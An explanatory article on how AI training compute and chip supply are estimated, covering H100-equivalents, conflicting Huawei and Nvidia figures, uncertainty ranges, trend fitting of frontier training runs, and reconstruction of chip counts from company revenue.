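# How reliable are forecasts of AI compute, training runs and chip supply?

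## What the figures measure and where they come from

Forecasts of AI progress often start from how much computation developers use to train a model, how many AI chips exist to supply it, and how fast both amounts grow. Companies publish few of these figures, so researchers, governments and financial analysts estimate them. Their estimates sometimes differ severalfold.

Estimates of chip supply can differ widely, as they do for Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's production capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" chips, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. In September the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, its analysts Patel, Kourabi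 and colleagues (2025) called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". The market research firm IDC later arrived at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Kessler's and SemiAnalysis's figures may not measure the same thing, since Kessler spoke of capacity and SemiAnalysis included chips built around silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Judging which figure is more accurate requires knowing what each one counts and what information the forecasters had.

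### Operations, chips and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations that a chip or data centre performs each second. (Chip makers write the speed as "FLOPS", which is a good way to confuse everybody.) Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train one model:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

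In an invented but plausible example, a training run uses 10,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, and performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an outsider's estimate of the number of chips is off by a factor of two, their estimate of the training compute will be off by the same factor.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so estimators count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its rated speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e.

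Shipments are the chips that designers sell or deliver in a period. The compute stock is the capacity of all chips accumulated up to a date, so this year's stock is last year's plus this year's shipments, minus chips that have worn out. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the world's stock above 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has since raised the estimate to about 20 million, with more than 10 million sold in 2025. Because roughly half the stock arrived in one year, retirements hardly matter, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves them out. But an error in the latest year's shipments changes the total by almost the same amount.

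Forecasters usually express growth rates as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year while the largest training run doubles every six months (again, invented rates). The run then needs twice the share of the world's chips each year, unless developers train for longer or get more out of each chip. A developer that begins with 1% of the stock would need all of it within seven years. A forecast of training compute that ignores chip supply can therefore hold for a few years and then require more chips than exist. Training runs constrain the stock less, because companies also use chips to run finished models for customers, which the industry calls inference. The stock can therefore grow quickly even if training runs stay the same size.

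H100e makes this arithmetic easy, but a chip has several rated speeds, depending on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser and the work faster. Epoch AI uses 8-bit ratings because the major laboratories now use 8-bit formats widely. It notes that the choice rarely matters, since halving the bits usually doubles the speed. For some chips, though, it matters a lot. Nvidia rates a site with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips at 700 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and 160 × 10¹⁸ on 16-bit ones, which is nearly 9 H100e per chip in the first format and about 4 in the second. Cambricon's Siyuan 590, a Chinese chip, rates lower at 8 bits. Epoch AI credits it with 0.26 H100e, whereas a reported 16-bit speed would make it about 0.35. Nvidia's headline speeds also overstate usable speed. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) explains that they assume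 the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, which nobody arranges in practice. The H100's headline 16-bit speed is 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and its usable ("dense") speed is 989 × 10¹².

The other weakness of H100e is that it measures only arithmetic, whichever number format is used. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with arithmetic slow enough to satisfy the export rules of the time but unusually fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that about 1.5 million H20s go to China and counts them as 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. The ratio would be about the same at 16 bits, because the H20 is a cut-down relative of the H100. Yet the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference, because a model generating text has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly, and memory speed often limits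 how fast it runs. The 224,000 figure is therefore reasonable for forecasting training but much too low for forecasting how many users China's companies can serve.

### What each kind of source records

| Source | What it records directly | What an estimator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts, which auditors check | Revenue from a class of products in a fiscal year; now and then, units sold | Prices, the mix of chips, calendar dates |
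| Executives' remarks | A number that the speaker chose to give | What the speaker was counting, and how roughly |
| Analysts' notes | The analyst's conclusion | The evidence and the model, which usually stay private |
| Official statements | A government's assessment | Its basis and exact scope |
| Customs records | Declared goods, with their value or weight, at a border | Which chips the goods contain; whatever smugglers moved |
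| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | The type and number of chips inside |
| Leaks | A document, or one person's account | Whether it is genuine, and everything around it |

Company accounts are the most reliable of these sources, but they seldom include the number of chips sold. Cambricon's 2025 annual report does, at 117,436, but that total combines data-centre chips with small embedded ones. AMD reports its AI chips together with its ordinary server processors. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so to match its sales to the calendar, Epoch AI assumes they are spread evenly across each fiscal quarter, which it admits is slightly inaccurate when sales are growing.

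Executives sometimes supply the missing count, but their wording can be ambiguous. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or switched on. Revenue figures can be unclear too. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could foresee half a trillion dollars of sales over "the next five quarters", moments after describing the same sum as cumulative. Nvidia's finance team later clarified his statement, as Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*. The chief financial officer's version, in GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*, covered the eight quarters from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, three of which were already over when Huang spoke.

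Satellite images work best when combined with other sources. For Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI used images and the company's own statements to estimate that the site had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 500,000 to 1 million. The range would be wider without Amazon's statements.

### Why published figures conflict

Most disagreements between figures come from missing data, differences in scope or evidence, or a source's stake in the number. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

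Sometimes nobody outside the companies has the data. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, for example, but when ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves firms headquartered in China, none would answer. Careful people will make different assumptions about the missing data, so estimates should span a wide range.

Differences of scope look like disagreements about facts but disappear once both sides define their terms. In his October speech, for example, Huang announced that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell chips, against 4 million of the previous generation, Hopper, over its entire life, excluding China. In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he explains that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI). He was using "GPU" to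 mean a die, a single piece of processed silicon. A Hopper chip has one processor die and a Blackwell chip has two, so his 6 million were 3 million chips as a buyer would count them, which is how Epoch AI reads the figure.

On that count Nvidia had shipped fewer Blackwells than Hoppers, but the Blackwells had far more total computing power. A B200, one of the main Blackwell models, is worth about 2.5 H100s, so 3 million of them equal about 7.5 million H100e. Mistaking the 6 million for whole chips would give 15 million H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's first estimate of the entire world's stock. Averaging the 6 million and the 3 million would give a meaningless 4.5 million, because the two figures count different units.

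Nvidia has not counted GPUs consistently either. In March 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that it would count dies from the Rubin generation onwards, so it would call a rack of 72 packaged chips the NVL144. By its 2026 conference Nvidia had returned to counting packages, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Planform And Groq 3 Integration*, and it called the rack the NVL72 in its own announcement. A series of "GPUs shipped" that spans both conventions without correction would contain a jump caused only by the change in counting.

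Estimators who agree on what to count can also get different figures because they use different evidence. A production chart from SemiAnalysis implies that Amazon added about 200,000 of its older AI chips in 2024. Subtracting the newer Trainium2 chips from the research firm Omdia's total for all of Amazon's AI chips that year leaves roughly 1 million. Epoch AI cannot tell how Omdia divided its total, so it keeps the whole range. It also considers whether the gap matters. The older chips each have about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even the high count would make them only about a fifth of the computing power in Amazon's own designs.

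Some figures come from people with an interest in the result. Kessler gave his figure of 200,000 at a hearing on the budget of the bureau that runs export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025), and a low figure suggests that the controls work. But he also warned against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later, a high figure helped the case for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, because if China can supply itself, a ban costs Nvidia sales and gains little. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites reports that the White House, when it decided to allow those sales, took into account an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator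 exports* compares that estimate with a reported Huawei plan for 600,000.

Supporters of the controls also have an interest in the figures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, describes 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000. But Patel and colleagues, who published the SemiAnalysis figure, also want strict controls. A source's interest in a number is a reason to ask for the evidence, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

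### Ranges, simulations and logarithmic scales

Careful estimators give a range along with their best guess. A 90% credible interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most of Epoch AI's intervals run from about the median divided by 1.5 to the median multiplied by 1.5, so a median estimate of 1 million chips has a range of roughly 670,000 to 1.5 million.

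The range of an estimate is harder to work out when it combines several uncertain inputs. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a shipment holds between 50,000 and 200,000 chips, with a median of 100,000, and 90% sure that the average chip is worth between 1 and 4 H100e, with a median of 2. Multiplying the low ends gives 50,000 H100e and multiplying the high ends gives 800,000, but if the inputs vary independently, both are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by repeatedly drawing a random value for each input, favouring the middle of its range, and multiplying the two. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws for its estimate of chip smuggling. In this example, the middle 90% of results would run from about 75,000 to 530,000 H100e, with a median of 200,000.

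That calculation treats errors as ratios, and so does a logarithmic scale on a chart. Equal distances on the scale stand for equal ratios, so 50,000 and 200,000 lie equally far from 100,000. Very wide ranges are misleading on an ordinary scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 17,500 and 780,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The midpoint of that range is about 400,000 on an ordinary scale, nearly three times the median, but about 117,000 on a logarithmic scale, which is much closer to the median. A logarithmic chart also turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, which is why most charts of training compute use one.

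The narrower range for the imaginary shipment holds only if the two inputs are independent. If one bad report had led the analyst to overstate both the number of chips and their quality, the errors would multiply and the true uncertainty would stretch back towards 50,000 to 800,000. Averaging cannot remove this kind of systematic error, which pushes many estimates the same way. Nor can more random draws, which only sample from the ranges the analyst entered. ChinaTalk's simulation of smuggling in 2025 originally gave a median of 240,000 H100e. Then news broke that prosecutors had accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The author raised the lower bound because of this single alleged scheme, ran the simulation again and got 312,000.

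## The view that trends can be fitted to uncertain training-run estimates

An error of a factor of two or three is serious in an estimate of one training run's size, but it matters far less in an estimate of growth, provided the quantity grows fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released five years later. Compute therefore rose about 1,700 times, or 4.3 times a year. If the Grok 4 figure is three times too high, the true rate was 3.5 times a year, and if it is three times too low, the rate was 5.3. A forecaster with only a rough estimate for Grok 4 can still be sure that the largest runs have grown several-fold a year.

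That calculation uses only two models. With dozens of models, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. Epoch AI therefore publishes estimates it knows are rough and fits a line through them, much as OpenAI did for an earlier trend in 2018. The line's reliability depends on whether the errors are independent and on which models have estimates.

### How outsiders estimate a run

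Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the methods behind its database of AI models. The one its researchers prefer starts from the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result once, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

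training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek published both inputs for its V3 model of December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only those 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The product 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 3 × 10²⁴. The calculation requires no knowledge of DeepSeek's chips.

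When a developer keeps the model's design secret but says something about its hardware, estimators multiply chips by time, rated speed and utilisation, the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip rated at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. So:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

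Two of those inputs, the number format and the utilisation, are guesses, because OpenAI disclosed neither. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation. Chips in large runs spend time waiting for memory and for each other, so utilisation is usually between 30% and 50%, and a wrong guess usually changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one V100 chip for a week but did not say how they used the chip, which alone could change the estimate fourfold.

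Some developers reveal only what they spent. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Dividing that cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If there is no information about spending either, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests (benchmarks) as a last resort. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then uses each curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median. Epoch AI tested the method by withholding the compute figures of known models and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of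 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For one early DeepSeek model, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

Two methods of estimating training compute can give quite different results for the same model. Epoch AI's list of the largest models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, apparently based on its benchmark scores. Epoch AI also estimated the run's hardware and duration for an analysis of OpenAI's spending. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, among other evidence, and estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, at 40% utilisation, gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the figure on the list. Even the low end of both ranges, at 30% utilisation, gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware-based figure is probably better, since Epoch AI says it has more evidence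 about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP.

To warn users about such differences, Epoch AI grades its entries. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The grades have had these numerical meanings since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. A model is graded Confident if its developer reports everything. MedBERT is graded Likely, and GPT-4 is graded Speculative because the information about its hardware and training time comes from second-hand reports.

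The Speculative grade is wide enough that a central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 allows anything from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. But each grade describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade implies. Epoch AI's list of the largest models uses different labels and puts GPT-4 in the middle category.

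### Fitting the line

The trend-fitter takes the logarithm of each estimate and looks for the straight line

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × date

that passes closest to the points, in the sense of having the smallest sum of squared vertical distances. The slope b converts into yearly growth as 10 to the power b. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a slope of 0.7 for frontier language models since 2020, which is growth of 5x a year or a doubling time of 5.2 months. "Frontier" here refers to the five largest models by training compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

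Epoch AI explains how it calculates such an interval for a related trend, the length of training runs. It regressed the logarithm of training time on publication date for 38 frontier models, then bootstrapped the regression, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of 38 from the original 38, so that some models appear more than once and others drop out, and fitting the line again each time. The interval is the middle 90% of the resulting slopes. Epoch AI estimated that training time grew 1.4x a year, with an interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

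How much of the uncertainty comes from poor estimates of single runs? Take 40 models spread evenly over five years, each known within a factor of 3 at 90%. On the logarithmic scale a factor of 3 is 0.48. If the errors are independent, the error in the slope is the error in one point divided by the square root of the number of models and by the spread of their dates. The square root of 40 is 6.3, and dates spread evenly over five years have a standard deviation of 1.44 years:

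0.48 ÷ (6.3 × 1.44) ≈ 0.052 per year

Ten to the power 0.052 is about 1.13, so the fitted growth rate is uncertain by about 13%, even though each estimate behind it could be off by a factor of three. A 5x trend therefore lies between 4.4x and 5.6x.

The result holds up well with worse data. If all 40 estimates were only Likely, the range would be 3.9x to 6.4x. If all 40 were Speculative, so that each could be wrong by a factor of 31, the range would be 3.4x to 7.3x, which still rules out training runs only doubling each year. Epoch AI's published interval of 4x to 6x is a little wider than 13% in each direction, as expected, because frontier models differ in size and would scatter around the line even if every developer published its FLOP.

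The method also requires data spanning several years, though. With the same eight models a year but only two years of data, the range widens to between 3.1x and 8.0x. A fitted trend is therefore useful for estimating average growth over five years, but not for detecting whether growth slowed last year. Epoch AI had this problem in 2024, when it estimated growth from all notable models released since its previous study in February 2022. The best estimate was 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

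### Errors that grow with time

The arithmetic above assumed that the errors were independent. But even if every estimate were double the true value, the line would move up without changing slope, so the growth rate would be unaffected. A systematic error that changes over the period would distort the growth rate.

If the estimates are accurate at the start and twice the true value four years later, the error grows by the fourth root of 2, or 1.19x, each year. If the fitted trend is 5x a year, true growth is then 5 ÷ 1.19, or 4.2x. If the later estimates are instead half the true value, true growth is 5 × 1.19, or 5.9x. This effect is a bit larger than that of the random errors, and it is harder to remove. Adding more models doesn't help if their estimates share the drift, and bootstrapping doesn't reveal it because every new sample contains the same error. The error also compounds when the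 trend is extended. Over another four years, total growth is about 310 times at 4.2x a year and 1,250 times at 5.9x.

The errors in these estimates are likely to drift somewhat over time. Developers keep learning how to get better performance from the same compute, so a recent model's high benchmark scores make its training compute look larger than it was. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its scores for this reason. Estimators also rely more on weak methods as more developers stop publishing details, so a bias in those methods affects more of the recent estimates than the early ones.

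Estimates can also depend on one another. The start-up Inflection said that its 2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI applies that percentage to its own estimate for GPT-4 and gets 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which it raises to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that much for its previous, weaker model. Averaging the estimates for GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 therefore counts some of the same evidence about GPT-4 twice.

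Even accurate figures can change in meaning. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. If the whole industry moved from 16 to 8 bits over four years, and one values an 8-bit operation at half a 16-bit one, the count would overstate growth over that period by a factor of two, as in the example. Correcting for this would reduce growth of 5x a year to 4.2x.

A simulation can account for errors shared across estimates. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what several companies' models cost to train without knowing the chips' utilisation or hourly price. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation of 50,000 draws. In each draw they picked one utilisation and one price and applied them to every model, because they judged that these mostly reflect market conditions at the time. If they had drawn separate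 values for each model, high and low values would have cancelled out and the final range would have been too narrow. Someone fitting a trend could treat drift the same way, by picking one rate of drift in each draw.

Still, drift would have to be very large to overturn the main finding. For true growth to be 2.5x a year instead of 5x, the ratio of estimated to true compute would have to double every year, making the estimates 16 times too high after four years. Epoch AI's check of the benchmark method found nothing close to that, though it could only check models with known compute. Drift is a reason to distrust the difference between 4x and 6x annual growth, but it gives little reason to doubt that training compute has grown several-fold a year.

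### Which models are on the chart

The choice of models can matter more than the errors in their estimates. Epoch AI fitted trends to several samples with data up to May 2024:

| Models in the sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Ten largest at the time | From 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
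| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| All notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which play the board game Go, used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Leaving them out seems reasonable for forecasting language models, but it raises the recent rate from 3.3x to 4.2x, a larger change than the 13% from random error in the earlier example.

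The 9.5x figure for language models has a different explanation. Language models started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020, so their early growth included a one-off catch-up. Extrapolating 9.5x would have projected that catch-up forward after it had ended. After 2020 the rate for the largest language models falls to 5.0x, though its interval still reaches above 7x.

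Epoch AI reports that most sensible analysis choices give training compute growth of 4x or 5x a year. Its results barely change when it counts anywhere from 1 to 20 models as the frontier. A longer series of AI models since 2010 gives 4.4x a year. This is decent evidence, but the samples overlap heavily, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent studies would.

Selecting the largest models also favors those whose compute has been overestimated, because nobody knows which models are truly the largest and the selection has to rely on estimates. If estimates have become less certain over the years, this bias has grown, and the fitted slope is somewhat too steep.

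Other models are missing from the data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 had an estimate of training compute. The database leaves out models that developers never reveal and adds others only after release, often months after training. Epoch AI thinks the largest models generally become public, which is plausible, but their training compute is still hard to estimate if developers won't say how they trained them.

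Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from about mid-2025, contains 33 models. Only Inflection-2 has a compute figure taken directly from the developer's announcement. Eight have no figure at all, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three are reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering a question, so their benchmark scores no longer indicate how much compute went into training. They were also among the most advanced models of their time, so estimates are most likely to be missing for the models that matter most to forecasters.

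The gap has since widened. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Growth of 5x a year would have taken the record past 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Perhaps no developer has trained a model that large, or perhaps several have and outsiders can't tell. As of November 2026, the newest pieces on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* cover topics such as chip sales, data centres and company spending, and none is about the size of a particular model's training run. The 5x rate is well supported from 2020 to mid-2025, but applying it to 2026 is extrapolation, and will remain so unless developers publish more, by choice or because the law requires it.

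The compute estimate for Grok 4, which is at the top of the chart, is shaky. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, based on what it knows about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. It warns that xAI's statements "are often vague". If 246 million H100-hours produced 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips ran at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, above the usual 30% to 50%. Either xAI did part of the training in 8-bit precision or one of the two figures is inaccurate.

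One example of this vagueness is xAI's statement, reported by Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving goals.) The statement doesn't include the amount used for Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If reinforcement learning was 1% of that and the rest of the training stayed the same size, Grok 4 took about 5.0 × 10²⁶. If it was 10%, Grok 4 took 8.7 × 10²⁶.

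### GPT-5 and the difference between largest and best

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this trend. The exact amounts are uncertain, but in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

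Its explanation relies on the difference between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, developers refine it for particular tasks. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found techniques that made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, though it added only about 2% to the total compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

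OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on big models are slow and expensive, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster". So OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as much as it could and released that.

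Does this refute the trend? Strictly speaking, no. The 5x figure is about the largest runs, and another company can continue the trend when OpenAI doesn't. Starting from the estimate for GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of 5x a year leads to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, released that month. (The match is partly luck, given how uncertain both figures are.)

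The trend is weak evidence of how much compute the leading models use, which is what people usually want to infer from it. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that time. A forecaster who applied the trend to the leading models would have overestimated the compute of most of them by more than a factor of ten, even with a perfectly fitted slope.

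Epoch AI expected the shortfall to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would then greatly increase the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. As of September 2026, no known run was larger than Grok 4's, so outsiders have had little evidence to test that prediction.

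Epoch AI also admits that "training compute" is hard to define. Developers can use a large model to write training material for a small one, and the small model's total could include or exclude the compute that went into the large one. Epoch's database counts the compute of a pre-trained model that developers build upon, but a model that only supplied text is a harder case. If developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, two careful estimators with the same information could report different trends.

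### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek reported that V3 cost $5,576,000, and many people did not believe it. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2,788,000 hours on H800 chips by a rental price of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. Pre-training took about 2.66 million of those hours. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

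The hours themselves are credible. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that Meta had needed 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many. On Epoch AI's figures, Meta's model also took 11 to 12 times as many FLOP, so both companies got about the same amount of work from each GPU-hour. Measured against the chips' 16-bit speed, each achieved about 35% utilisation.

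DeepSeek did some of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which the chip does faster, so one might have expected it to need fewer hours. Epoch AI wrote that the numbers were "if anything high" for a model of this design.

SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's costs at about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them. According to TechSpot, the estimate covers around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The two companies use the chips for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. In a year, 50,000 chips can supply 438 million chip-hours, and V3's training took 0.6% of that. The $1.6 billion purchase price of the whole fleet is therefore consistent with a $5.6 million rental bill for one run. Some people mistook the rental bill for the cost of building the company, and putting the fleet's price on a chart of training runs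 would also be misleading.

Other companies also spend far more on research than on the runs that produce their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of it to final training runs. Two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, published accounts when they went public. Final runs made up 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, although MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models, whose compute is poorly known. Final runs may account for a larger share of actual FLOP than of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

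A trend in final training runs also tracks the growth of total research compute, as long as final runs use a constant share of it. That share probably fell at OpenAI in 2025. The company's final run for GPT-5 was likely smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

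## The view that chip supply can be reconstructed from company accounts

Outsiders have more evidence when they count chips than when they estimate a training run. A company can train a model in private, but it can't acquire a million chips that way, because making the silicon, attaching the memory, invoicing the buyer, putting up a building and connecting it to the grid all leave records.

People who trust hardware counts argue that revenue limits how wrong an estimate can be. Nvidia can keep its unit sales secret, but it has to report its revenue, so an outsider mostly needs to work out the price per chip. They also argue that analysts can check different records against one another. An estimate of chip sales is too high if it would require more memory than the world's factories made, and probably too low if satellite images show data centres with room for more chips than it allows. Epoch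 AI has built a set of linked public datasets on this principle, covering chip sales, components, data centres, and the companies that own and use the chips.

### Nvidia, from revenue to chips

The Nvidia estimate starts from the compute revenue in the company's quarterly accounts. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into networking (cables, switches and so on) and compute, which covers chips and the server parts that come with them. Compute revenue was about $264 billion from February 2022 to October 2025. A few percent of that was for software and cloud services, which Epoch AI leaves out.

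The next step is to divide each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish the split, but its executives say a good deal about it when they present results. For example, they reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Chips for the Chinese market, such as the H20, made up about 15% of sales while Nvidia could legally export them. Over the whole period, Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the two main Hopper chips, the H100 and the later H200, which has more memory.

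Nvidia doesn't publish its chip prices either. Reported prices for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the chip alone and others include a share of the server. In one breakdown, an eight-chip server sold for 38% more than its chips. The effect on Nvidia's revenue per chip is smaller, because other companies, such as Dell, assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI uses price ranges wide enough to allow for this: $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

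Production costs can help estimate a chip's price when there are few price reports. The H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, which adds about $1,000 to the cost of making it. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of a chip's price left after production costs, is usually about 75%. If it earns the same margin on the extra memory, an H200 sells for about $4,000 more than an H100.

At an average of $30,000 a chip, the calculation is:

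$126 billion ÷ $30,000 per chip = 4.2 million chips

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so 4.2 million chips equal 4.2 million H100e. Nvidia sold 5.0 million chips if the true average price was $25,000, or 3.6 million if it was $35,000. That range is sizeable, but estimates of single training runs can be off by a factor of three or far more.

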